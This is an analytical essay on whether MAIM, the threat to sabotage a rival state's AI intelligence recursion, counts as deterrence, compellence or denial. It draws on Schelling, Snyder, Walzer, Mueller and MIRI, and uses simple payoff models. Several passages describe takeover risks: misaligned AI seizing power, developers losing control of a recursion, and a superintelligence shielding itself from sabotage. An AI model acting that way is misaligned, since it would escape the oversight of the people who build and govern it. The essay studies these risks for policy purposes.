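Even if an attack on an AI laboratory today would be preventive, a threat to attack one later could still be deterrence. MAIM's defenders say it is, because a state can escape attack by avoiding an intelligence recursion. Whether they are right depends on how much the target must give up and whether doing so would keep it safe.

### Who has to act first

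The standard account of deterrence and compellence comes from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling explains the difference with two cars in the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the next driver has to decide whether to crash. If the second driver wants the parked car to move, he has to drive at it too fast to stop, while leaving its owner time to get out of the way. A threatener can therefore prepare and wait when deterring, but when compelling he usually has to act, and often has to keep hurting the other side until it gives in.

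A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline. The deadline has to give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Suppose China demanded that American companies scale back their automated research. It would have to say how much automation was acceptable, by what date and for how long. It would also need a penalty it could sustain until the companies complied. It would have fewer of these details to settle if it instead demanded that the companies never begin fully autonomous research.

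Both kinds of threat need an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives the target a choice only if stopping will save him. A target who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* accordingly includes assurances in its definition of deterrence.

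Schelling thinks a deterrent threat makes assurance easier, because each year that the target holds back without being attacked confirms the promise not to attack. A state that gives in to a compellent threat has no such record to rely on and has to worry about further demands. If China closed a research programme under American pressure, the United States might then demand that it shrink its data centres.

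### Starting and stopping

"Do not begin a recursion" is a deterrent threat, while "stop your current programme" is a compellent one. The Cuban missile crisis involved both kinds. Kennedy had to demand that the Soviets remove their missiles only because an earlier American warning against installing them had failed.

A threat against AI research can turn from deterrence into compellence without any change in its wording, because the research becomes autonomous by degrees, whereas the Soviet missiles were either in Cuba or not. If China had threatened in 2025 to sabotage fully automated research, it would have forbidden something nobody was doing. If the share of Anthropic's research that its models lead rose from about a quarter to 90 per cent, the same threat would require the company to change how it already worked.

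The two governments may also disagree about the baseline. American officials might see steady growth in AI research as normal and a Chinese threat as an attempt to interrupt it. Chinese officials might think the normal state is one in which neither country can dominate the other, and see an American recursion as the disruption. In a territorial dispute, the original border at least shows what the defender wants back, but AI research has no such border.

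A state may also find it humiliating to comply with a threat against something it hasn't started. Schelling gives the example of the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay, whose water supply Fidel Castro cut off. The United States could have left without embarrassment because of a drought, but leaving because of Castro would have looked like submission. If OpenAI dropped its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher after a Chinese threat, everyone would know why, even though no recursion had begun.

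The demand is also harder to obey if it specifies a result instead of a particular act. Schelling gives the example of a father who tells his son to get better grades, which the boy may try and fail to do. In TIME, MAIM's proponents hoped that states would be "deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether". A government can order its companies not to run a recursion, but it can't easily prove that it has stopped pursuing unilateral power.

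### The robber's threat

A robber who says "your money or your life" also offers his victim a way to avoid harm. His demand is compellent, because the victim has to hand something over. If he adds "don't shout or I'll shoot", that threat is deterrence on the ordinary definition, since the victim only has to stay quiet, but that doesn't make anyone judge him less harshly.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling makes avoidability a condition of all coercion, including blackmail and kidnapping. A kidnapper's threat is avoidable if he returns the victim unharmed once the family pays the ransom, but he has still committed a violent crime. Avoidability therefore distinguishes coercion from brute force, but it can't distinguish deterrence from compellence or make a threat legitimate.

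An account of what each side has a right to do seems to be missing. The robber's victim is entitled to keep his money, whereas a trespasser told "leave or I'll call the police" is not entitled to stay. The threatener's rights matter too, since a householder may call the police but a robber may not shoot. Even a right to do what one threatens isn't always enough to justify the threat. A blackmailer may be free to publish an embarrassing truth, yet most people think it wrong of him to demand money for keeping quiet.

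The dispute over MAIM is therefore partly about whether a state has a right to automate AI research on its own territory. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the aggressive act, so they say that critics who call the threat coercive mistake "self-defense for aggression". If they are right, the threat resembles the householder's, but if states have a right to do such research, it is closer to the robber's, however clearly the threatener explains how to avoid harm.

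An agreement could settle the question for the states that joined it. If the United States and China both promised not to run a recursion, each would give up any right it had to run one, although they would still have to agree on how to enforce the promise. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter", even in a country outside the agreement. That country would have promised nothing, so the members would need some other justification, such as the danger to themselves.

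A threat against recursion can therefore be deterrence in Schelling's sense and still be wrong. Calling it deterrence makes it sound justified because the best-known deterrent threats protected the threatener's own territory or its allies.

### The price of restraint

Rehman and his RAND colleagues object that the target might race even if it believed the threat. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as the victim of a maiming attack, because it loses its programme either way. This would be a serious problem under Schelling's theory, because coercion can work only if the target loses less by complying than it would from the threatened harm.

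The objection is easier to assess with some arithmetic. Let V be the value of winning the race, q the chance of winning despite the threat, L the loss if a rival maims the project, and R the cost of restraint, all measured from the state's present position. R includes abandoned investments, lost business and any ground the state loses to its rivals. On average, racing is worth

qV − (1 − q)L

and restraint is worth −R. Suppose that V is 100, q is 0.1, and L and R are both 20. Racing is worth 10 − 18, or −8, while restraint is worth −20. The state races even though it expects to fail nine times out of ten.

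As long as L and R are equal, no change to the other figures makes restraint better. The state loses no more by failing than by holding back, so racing is better by q(V + L), which is positive whenever the state has any chance of success. More reliable sabotage shrinks this advantage but can't reverse it. Even if the state lost 18 instead of 20 by holding back, it would choose restraint only if its chance of success were below about 1.7 per cent.

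| Case | V | q | L | R | Racing | Restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | −8 | −20 | Race |
| Cheaper restraint | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | −8 | −2 | Hold back |
| Heavier loss | 100 | 0.1 | 60 | 20 | −44 | −20 | Hold back |
| Better-protected project | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | −2 | Race |

With the other starting figures unchanged, the threat works if R falls below 8. The simplest way to lower R is to forbid less. This is part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to RAND. They tie the threat to especially risky methods, so a state that complies can keep the rest of its AI programme. The reply is good if the remaining methods are valuable, but weaker if recursion is central to what companies want to do. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier companies are planning for recursion.

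Rivals can also lower R by sharing the benefits of AI or accepting the same limits. If China held back while the United States continued, China might face the domination it feared. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them. He offers this as part of an alternative to MAIM, but it would also make a MAIM threat easier to obey.

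Alternatively, the threatener can raise L, which has to exceed about 33 if R stays at 20. Losing the project accounts for only 20 of that, so the rest has to come from sanctions, attacks on other assets or other punishment. The target also has to believe that the extra punishment is likely enough. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing 60 instead of 20, its expected loss is 30, racing is worth −17, and it still races. The chance has to be above one in three to deter it. A threatener who would suffer badly from the resulting conflict may find it hard to convince the target that the chance is that high.

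Protecting the project has the opposite effect. The resilience that Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend would raise q and lower L, because attacks would fail more often and do less damage. In the last row of the table, racing is worth 12, so the state would race even if restraint did it no harm. A very large prize has a similar effect. If V were 1,000 in the first three rows, the state would race in all of them.

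These figures assume that a state which holds back is safe. Suppose instead that there is a probability s that a rival sabotages it anyway, for example because of poor intelligence. Restraint is then worth

−R − sL

With R at 2 and L at 20, the state is better off racing once s exceeds 0.3. Heavier punishment is a poor substitute for assurance because it also increases what a complying state would lose in a mistaken attack. The false alarms that AI Frontiers warned of weaken the threat because they make restraint less safe.

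### Seven conditions for deterrence

*Refining MAIM*, the April 2025 MIRI essay, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems under each. Its framework draws on earlier work by Mazarr. The essay appeared in a series whose pieces represent only their authors' views.

| Condition | Problem for MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | It can approach full automation in small steps |
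| The threatener can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do |
| The threatener can communicate the line clearly | The MAIM paper does not define a "destabilizing" project precisely |
| The threatener seems able to act | Sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| The threatener seems willing to act | Missile strikes risk escalation, though an escalation ladder could help to show resolve |
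| The penalty outweighs the likely gain | A delay is a small price for a chance of world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take extreme risks |

The last condition also lends some support to MAIM's defenders. The arithmetic above compares averages, but MIRI notes that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that will probably fail, even if its average value is better. In the starting case, a government might prefer a certain loss to a small chance of victory if it feared that a failed bid would lead to war. MIRI also says governments might instead let private companies race because they fear losing whatever chance they have.

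MAIM's proponents hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that the threat works only if states can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and that without inspections they may not be able to. A state that can't tell would have to back its demand by threatening something other than the suspect project, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. MIRI calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

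Such a threat would be compellent, since the target would have to open its data centres. It would also be hard to combine with assurance. Schelling argues that a penalty should have some connection with the demand, because the connection helps show what the threatener wants and where its demands end. If the Soviet Union had harassed flights to Berlin, it would have been fairly clear which flights it wanted to stop. If it had harassed flights over the North Pole to stop the ones to Berlin, the airlines might have wondered what else it would demand. A government whose power stations were threatened over a dispute about inspections would have the same worry.

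MIRI proposes moving the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than research methods, and a state that crossed the line would still be a long way from superintelligence. MIRI also suggests further work on inducements, including credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

The earlier line makes monitoring easier but weakens the other things that make a threat deterrent. Advanced chip factories and large data centres already exist, so a demand to close them would be compellence. It would also raise R, because the target would lose medical, commercial and scientific uses of AI along with the dangerous ones, a loss that MIRI partly acknowledges. A ban on new data centres above a certain size would avoid compellence and raise R less, but it would leave the existing ones running.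 The promises to share benefits therefore matter because without them an earlier line could make racing more attractive than obedience.

### Sabotage already under way

A threat concerns the future, so damage a government has already done isn't a threat, though it can show that more will follow. Schelling describes "active" deterrence, in which a state begins to resist after the forbidden act has started and hopes the other side will stop once it sees that the threat is real. This requires the forbidden act to take time, so it could work only against a fairly slow recursion.

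Whether the saboteur is making a threat also depends on what it hopes to achieve. Schelling points out that a government can use prison either to keep criminals off the streets or to frighten people out of committing crimes. Confinement works when many criminals are behind bars, while deterrence works when few people have to be imprisoned. By the same test, covert attrition succeeds each time it ruins a training run, while a campaign of threats succeeds when less and less sabotage is needed.

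MIRI's author saw something closer to attrition in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. The author had yet to see sabotage or even missile strikes halt AI development in such a game, but acknowledged that the sample was limited.

Players may carry on after being sabotaged because they have less left to lose. Suppose that sabotage has already made a state lose 15 of the 20 it had at stake, and has cut its chance of success from 10 per cent to 5. If it continues, it risks only the remaining 5, so racing is now worth 5 − 4.75, or 0.25. That is better than stopping if stopping brings any loss. The saboteur has used up most of its leverage by carrying out most of its threat, unless it can threaten a new kind of harm or the target rebuilds.

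Sabotage in progress can therefore be a threat as long as the saboteur still has serious harm in reserve and the target knows how to make the sabotage stop. By then it is usually a compellent threat. A missile strike that destroyed a project's only large data centre would leave the attacker with little to offer in return for compliance. Like a reprisal, the strike might discourage the same state from rebuilding or another state from trying, but it would have stopped the first project by force.

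## Whether disabling a project is deterrence by denial

A government that wrecked a rival's laboratory would have used force, but it might still call its policy deterrence by denial, because a state that expected to lose its project would have little reason to start it. The label is attractive because most people associate denial with soldiers defending their own border, which few regard as aggression.

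### Snyder's account of denial

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder defines deterrence as discouraging an enemy from attacking, and defence as limiting the harm if the enemy attacks anyway. Snyder's potential attacker considers how much the objective is worth, how the defender might respond, what losses each response would inflict, and how likely the attack would be to succeed against each response. Punishment deters mainly by raising the attacker's expected losses, and denial by lowering the chance of success.

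If the Soviet Union had tried to seize West Germany, American bombers could have made the conquest ruinous, but they could not have held the border. NATO could have held it with enough divisions, and Soviet planners who knew this would have expected to fail. The divisions would also have been useful if deterrence had failed, whereas burning Soviet cities would not have won back any territory. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) lists this usefulness after deterrence fails as one advantage of denial. Another is that a state can display its defences in exercises, but can't as easily prove that it is willing to carry out a punishment.

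Denial requires strong forces in the right place. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) contrasts them with "tripwires", small forces meant to trigger retaliation if attacked. Countries that could defend themselves locally had less reason to worry about whether the United States would retaliate. Yamashita writes in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that this worry seemed less pressing in Japan because Soviet conventional forces in the Far East did not have as large an advantage.

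### How later writers widened the term

Alex Wilner applied deterrence by denial to terrorism in *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011). The threat of death may mean little to a suicide bomber, but he still wants his bomb to reach its target. Guards and barriers can therefore discourage him even when no punishment would.

Joseph Nye made a similar argument about hackers in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Good defences and quick recovery use up an attacker's time and money, and they work even if the victim never learns who attacked. Cyber defences stop only some intrusions, so denial here means making attacks less worthwhile on average. *Beyond deterrence* notes that states have often preferred to invest in offence.

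The third extension was to counterproliferation, the effort to cope with the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Robert Joseph and John Reichart argued in 1999 that the United States could discourage enemies from using such weapons by denying them any benefit. Protective suits, vaccines and missile defences would let American troops keep fighting. American forces could also destroy the weapons before the enemy used them.

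Wilner's and Nye's examples keep the basic structure of Snyder's account, because the defences do nothing until someone attacks. Joseph and Reichart move closer to MAIM by including strikes on weapons an enemy has not yet used. But they were mainly concerned with enemies the United States was already fighting or about to fight, and destroying a laboratory in peacetime goes much further.

### The case for calling MAIM denial

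Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM a deterrence regime, and denial explains better than punishment how it could deter. If American officials expect China to disable any intelligence recursion within weeks, the threat lowers their estimate of the project's chance of success, in Snyder's terms, without changing the other parts of their calculation.

Like NATO's divisions, MAIM's sabotage is also useful if the threat fails to deter, because it still sets the project back. Sabotage does not have to work every time to make a project look like a poor investment, and the same is true of Nye's cyber defences.

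In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that an attacker with little to lose by trying has little reason to hold back, even if denial makes its chance of success tiny. Conventional invasions are expensive. Frontier AI projects are too, but a company that attempts a recursion probably risks only part of that money, because it would have built most of its data centres anyway and can use them for ordinary business if the attempt fails.

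Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 5 per cent chance of surviving sabotage. If the company loses all 100 when the project fails, the attempt is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 2,000. If the company can recover 90 by selling other AI services, the prize only has to exceed 200. A saboteur could make failure more expensive by destroying the data centres as well as the research, but the additional loss would deter the company as a punishment would.

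### The trigger and the cost of a mistake

NATO's divisions would have fired when Soviet tanks crossed the border. The American Interest includes such a clear trigger in the definition of deterrence by denial, since physical contact with an invading enemy activates the defence and leaves "little room for misinterpretation". A saboteur under MAIM would have to act on an intelligence assessment of research inside another country, before that country had used the results against anyone.

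This difference matters most when the assessment is wrong. If NATO had wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to invade, its soldiers would have waited in their positions and the Soviet Union would have lost nothing. If China wrongly believes that an American company has begun a recursion, it destroys the company's work. A state that doesn't attack therefore has little to fear from purely defensive forces, but MAIM needs inspections and promises to provide the same assurance.

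The expectation of failure is also too broad to be the only test of denial. In 1807 British forces bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. About a century later Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain do the same to the growing German fleet. The king thought he was mad. If Britain had warned Berlin that it would sink the fleet before Germany could finish it, the warning would have given Germany a reason to expect failure. But sinking the ships would still have been a preventive attack, even if Britain had called the warning "denial." Some German leaders did fear another Copenhagen, but Germany kept building its fleet.

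MAIM comes closest to classical denial if the saboteur waits until a recursion is under way and its developers are losing control. Disrupting the recursion at that point would be somewhat like shooting down a missile in flight, because it could cause harm without any further decision by its owner. The comparison is much weaker if the developers still control the system, and it fails if the saboteur disables a data centre a year early because it might later host a recursion. On Snyder's account, most maiming attacks would not be denial, although the threat of them could discourage a project in the same way as denial.

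Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance is an act of war. If they are right, sabotage counters aggression as it occurs, but their premise does not come from Snyder's theory.

### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller instead asks how a state could prevent attacks on its AI projects, assuming that fear of its progress might lead a rival to attack them. He sorts the measures into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". These correspond roughly to denial, punishment and positive incentives.

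Most of the first approach is denial in Snyder's sense, with the AI project in the place of West Germany. The owner can intercept attacks, conceal, disguise or strengthen its facilities, and keep spare capacity, possibly in allied countries, so that it can recover. It needs to protect data centres from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from assassination or bribery. These measures do not depend on a threat, so a potential attacker can take them into account without guessing whether the owner would carry one out.

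The disadvantage is that the owner must spend money on protection and accept slower research in advance. An AI industry also has many weak points, and protecting most of them may achieve little if an attacker can target the rest.

Mueller allows that the same logic could extend to preventive attacks on a rival's offensive capabilities. The United States might, for example, disable a Chinese cyber unit that was preparing to sabotage American laboratories. He warns that such attacks could lead to a major war. A defender of MAIM could fairly point out that even Mueller's defensive category includes striking first. But the attacks he describes would target a force that could attack an AI project, while attacks under MAIM would target the project itself.

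The second approach relies on retaliation. Mueller thinks damaging the attacker's own AI sector in return would often be too weak a punishment, because a state that was losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". Threats of heavier retaliation are harder to believe, especially in response to a small or deniable attack. A state could make escalation seem more likely by putting possible targets near civilian populations, the reverse of MAIM's advice to build data centres far from cities. Attackers who expect to remain anonymous are the hardest to deter by retaliation, though Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

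The third approach makes peace more attractive. A state may attack despite poor odds if it thinks not attacking would be worse, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller suggests that exchanges of technology or greater openness might make Chinese leaders less desperate about an American lead. Benefits work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, because a one-time concession gives that side no reason to keep its promise afterwards.

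Mueller says MAIM's advice to leave AI projects vulnerable belongs in this third category, but a vulnerable American project reassures China only if China believes it could do enough damage. He doubts that the government could easily keep American projects vulnerable, because the AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. These companies may also resist paying for better protection, so the government could have trouble either leaving projects vulnerable or protecting them.

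### Why the same word supports opposite advice

In Mueller's chapter, denial succeeds when an attack on an AI project looks likely to fail, so the project must be protected. If MAIM is denial, it requires the project to be vulnerable, since it succeeds when an attack looks likely to make the project fail. Mueller writes that a state cannot maximise both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure.

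A small model shows why a compromise could be dangerous. Let p be the chance that an attack would disable a project. The rival gains B from disabling it and pays c to attack, so attacking is worthwhile if

pB > c

The owner gains V if the project survives and loses I by attempting it. If it expects an attack, racing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)V > I

Suppose B and V are both 100, c is 20 and I is 10. The rival attacks if p is above 0.2, and the owner races unless p is above 0.9.

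| Chance that an attack would succeed | What the owner does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 per cent | Races | Holds back |
| Between 20 and 90 per cent | Races | Attacks |
| Above 90 per cent | Holds back | Has no reason to attack |

Strong protection prevents the attack and extreme vulnerability prevents the race, but with these figures, any level of protection in between leads to both. A government that compromised between MAIM's advice and Mueller's by protecting its projects moderately might therefore do worse than one that followed either consistently.

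The dangerous range shrinks if the rival would lose more by attacking or the owner would gain less by winning. If the rival would lose 50 by attacking, perhaps because the owner could identify it and retaliate, it attacks only when p is above 0.5. If an agreement to share the benefits cuts the owner's gain from winning to 50, the owner stops racing once p exceeds 0.8. Mueller recommends better ways of identifying attackers partly because they interfere little with his other approaches.

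The model also assumes that both governments know p. If American officials think an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and Chinese officials think it has a 50 per cent chance, the Americans race without expecting an attack, and the Chinese attack. A state could bring this about by hiding its protection to keep saboteurs guessing.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller choose protection in AGI Rideout, the strategy they published at RAND in April 2026. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack meant absorbing it before retaliating, so that a government did not have to launch its missiles on the first warning.

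The strategy has two main parts, both forms of denial. First, it would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and disrupt research less. This is meant to discourage attacks by a rival that fears falling behind. Second, the United States would develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. This is meant to discourage aggression by a state whose forces AI has strengthened.

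The second part is an alternative to disabling a rival's project. The United States would try to ensure that China could not use advanced AI to win a war, rather than prevent China from building it. American forces would act when China attacked, as NATO's divisions would have done if the Soviet Union had attacked. This approach is much closer to Snyder's idea than sabotage is, and it avoids the problem of judging a research programme from outside.

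In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (September 2026), Mueller said that the usual picture of a winner-takes-all race distracts governments from stabilising the competition along the way. Frelinger added that countries act unpredictably when everything depends on expectations about the future. Their argument does not require a particular definition of AGI. In an earlier chapter, Mueller similarly advised the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, since a worried rival might believe it. He admitted that the American government has little control over such exaggeration, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

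Rideout is not a plan for winning the race or restricting the pace of AI progress, two goals that attract governments to other strategies. The United States would accept some inefficiency in return for safety from attack, and would have to accept that China might also build very advanced AI behind strong protection. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium involves much the same risk but adds a formal pledge not to attack.

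The strategy is most convincing if new military capabilities arrive slowly enough for the United States to counter them. Fearon's argument that nuclear powers could preserve their ability to retaliate supports the strategy. But if superintelligence could produce weapons faster than anyone could counter them, as MAIM's proponents fear, American defences might fail when first needed, and by then it would be too late to disable the project.

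The second part could also alarm China, which might see American systems for countering its new weapons as an attempt to escape Chinese retaliation. Each superpower had a similar worry about the other's missile defences before the 1972 treaty. Frelinger and Mueller's first part is less alarming, because a well-protected data centre cannot shoot down a missile. It would worry China mainly if China expected the AI inside to produce a system that could.

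## Whether building superintelligence is aggression or a shared hazard

Protecting American data centres would be the wrong policy if China had a good enough reason to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest two reasons. One is that a state seeking dominance through superintelligence is committing aggression, so a rival that sabotages its project acts in self-defence. The other is that the builders may lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including their own. MAIM's proponents tend to present these reasons together, but the two require different evidence and justify different responses.

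Safety research could lower the total danger that an American superintelligence project poses to China while giving China a better case for accusing the United States of aggression, as some invented figures show. Suppose Chinese analysts think the project has a 60 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence its owners control and a 40 per cent chance of producing one that nobody controls. If they expect owners in control to subjugate China one time in four, the total danger is 55 per cent, of which 15 points come from an American decision and 40 from an accident. If safety research then raises the chance of control to 90 per cent, the total danger falls to 32.5 per cent, but the part that comes from an American decision rises to 22.5 points.

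A government deciding how worried to be about a rival's superintelligence can add the risk of deliberate harm to the risk of an accident. It can't justify an attack on the rival that way, because it can't accuse the rival of intending an accident.

### The 1974 definition

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) covers the use of armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. Its examples include invasion, bombardment and the blockade of ports. A missile strike on a data centre in another state would qualify as bombardment, but training an AI system doesn't qualify, however dangerous the result, because it involves no armed force. The first use of force in breach of the UN Charter counts as evidence of aggression unless the Security Council decides otherwise, for instance because the act was too minor. Under Article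 5 of the Definition, no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression.

Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the definition carries little authority. Elizabeth Wilmshurst observes in *Definition of Aggression*, an introductory note written for the UN in 2008, that the Security Council has hardly ever used the definition and that lawyers dispute whether the whole text reflects customary law. The UN needed four special committees and more than twenty years to agree on it. The definition's list of examples is also open, so the Council could in principle add a bid for superintelligence, though in practice an American or Chinese veto would prevent this.

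A better reply is that the drafters were thinking of armies. In a later essay on aggression, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that aggression is wrong because it threatens a community and its members, and that crossing a border is only a sign of that threat. An aggressor forces people to fight and die for the state that protects their common life. A country with a controlled superintelligence might threaten another community in this way without sending soldiers. But Walzer is fairly strict about what counts as a threat.

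### Intent, preparation and the risk of waiting

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy has shown a manifest intent to injure it, is preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and has created a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. This is looser than the traditional requirement of an imminent attack. Walzer approves of Israel's strike in June 1967 even though he thinks Egypt probably didn't intend to start the war. By then President Nasser had announced that Egypt's aim in any war would be to destroy Israel.

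An American AI project is a poor example of intent to injure. Walzer doesn't count leaders' boasts as threats unless they offer injury in some material way, so Chinese officials could not show such intent just by pointing out that the American government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. A closer parallel to Nasser's speech would be an American president announcing that the United States would use the finished system to disarm China.

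The condition about preparation is also hard to meet. Walzer says that a military build-up in an ordinary arms race is not a threat unless it breaks a formal or tacit limit. The United States and China have no such limit on AI research. If they agreed to ban intelligence recursion and American officials then secretly allowed it, China would have much better evidence of a threat. The charge of aggression is therefore weakest now, and would be most convincing once the two countries had the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to encourage.

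MAIM's proponents can most easily show that waiting is risky, because a finished superintelligence might be able to protect itself from sabotage. If that were enough to justify an attack, their position would resemble that of Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist whom Walzer criticises. Vattel looked for a growth in power, earlier signs of ambition and a refusal to give guarantees. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly treat a state as having confirmed its hostility if it fortifies its project and refuses inspections. Walzer rejects attacks based on such signs because the soldiers they kill may have been doing nothing threatening. His objection is stronger for data centres, where the technicians are usually civilians.

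Even if a bid for dominance were an act of war, Walzer's treatment of the 1967 war suggests that this wouldn't settle whether to attack it. Walzer considers dating that war from the day Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran, since Israel had warned for years that it would regard a closure as grounds for war. He still insists that the start of violence is "a crucial moral event" that needs its own justification.

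### Whether a winner could dominate

The charge of aggression also depends on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. Hendrycks and Khoja fear it could get around mutual assured destruction. James Fearon doubts this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He thinks a cyberattack on a country's nuclear command system would probably disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia's concerns about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences can't stop.

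Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth and conventional strength achieve against a nuclear power. The United States has a far larger economy and thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war between great powers was like a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decided the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that AGI had made enormously rich could still be the one to back down if its rival cared more about the stakes.

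If Fearon is right, an American lead in AI doesn't put China's survival at risk, and the case for self-defence is much weaker. He concludes that fear of a sudden wonder weapon or a shift in global power justifies neither an intensive arms race nor preemptive attack. But his argument applies only to countries with well-hidden nuclear weapons. Indonesia or Brazil would have more reason than China to fear domination, but far less ability to sabotage an American laboratory.

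Karl Mueller's warning that leaders act on what they believe about AI still applies. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks that a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first". This is a good reason to expect attacks, but it doesn't justify them. Walzer holds that fear alone gives no right to strike. He considers the Israelis' fear in 1967 justified because Nasser had intentionally put them in real danger. A Chinese government that sincerely overestimated an American project might deserve less blame for attacking it, but its mistake wouldn't turn the project into aggression.

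Fearon largely acknowledges a limit to his argument. He can't say how a country would defend itself against AI that could control people's minds, and he thinks discussion becomes pointless if AGI can have any power that physics permits. The only rational policy would then be to destroy such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire these powers first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own initiative, so his reassurance about nuclear deterrence tells us little about losing control of AI.

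### A danger to the builder as well

Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies could justifiably object to a recursion. Britain might be able to live with American dominance, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten Britain as much as it would threaten China. The British government could therefore object to an American project without accusing Washington of hostile intentions, and so could any other government, however friendly it was and however little AI research it did.

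The objection also applies to the objector's own research. If China attacked an American recursion because nobody knew how to control the result, it couldn't reasonably use the same methods to run its own. It might claim to have better safeguards, but other countries would want to check them. MIRI accordingly describes MAIM as including limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against its rivals. A government that instead pleads self-defence can more easily excuse its own project by saying it is building superintelligence only to avoid subjugation, but its rival can say the same.

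*Against racing to AGI* argues that a race endangers even the winner. It lists five catastrophic risks: misaligned AI seizing power, malicious use of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a series of disruptions ending in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as people come to depend on them. A technical method for making AI do what its developers intend would by itself remove only the first. A country that won the race would still face the other four risks and would have had less time to prepare for them.

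The paper also points out that lasting dominance requires somebody to remain in control. An intelligence explosion might give one country a large lead, but it would also make control harder to keep. The more reckless a project is, the stronger the case for treating it as a hazard rather than expecting its owner to rule the world.

### When a hazard justifies force

A country can have every right to complain about a danger across its border without having a right to bomb it. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged land in the United States, and it set limits on the smelter's emissions. The damage clearly would not have justified an American attack on the smelter.

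Emergencies sometimes justify more. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in international waters. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more reached the coast, and no government protested. The UN's International Law Commission later used the case to illustrate necessity, a plea that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. Under the commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. The plea can't excuse aggression, and it isn't available to a state that contributed to the emergency. A minor cyber operation against a runaway AI project might qualify, but probably not if the state behind it had been racing too. A missile strike on a staffed data centre, unlike the bombing of an abandoned ship, could kill people.

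David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) gives a more general reason for caution. Luban values the rule against using force first mainly because it prevents wars, and he thinks a general right of prevention would make them too frequent. He would allow a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states, but not for threats whose gravity doesn't depend on the target's deliberate actions. A loss of control seems to fall outside his exception, since the builders would be trying to avoid it. They would start the recursive self-improvement deliberately, but scientists also deliberately open laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and governments deliberately run old reactors. A rule that let carelessness justify an attack would permit a great many of them.

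The philosopher Randall Dipert is less worried about a general permission for preventive war. He argued in 2006 that some preventive wars are moral, and that most intuitions against them are about what the attacker can know. His definition covers attacks on a nation that is expected to attack later, so a strike meant only to stop an accident wouldn't count as preventive war. His point about knowledge still matters, because developers themselves may disagree about whether their system is escaping their control, and a foreign government would usually know less than they do. Dipert's approach would favour waiting for better evidence, which is a problem if conclusive evidence would arrive only after control had been lost.

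### Making the attacker answer for its claims

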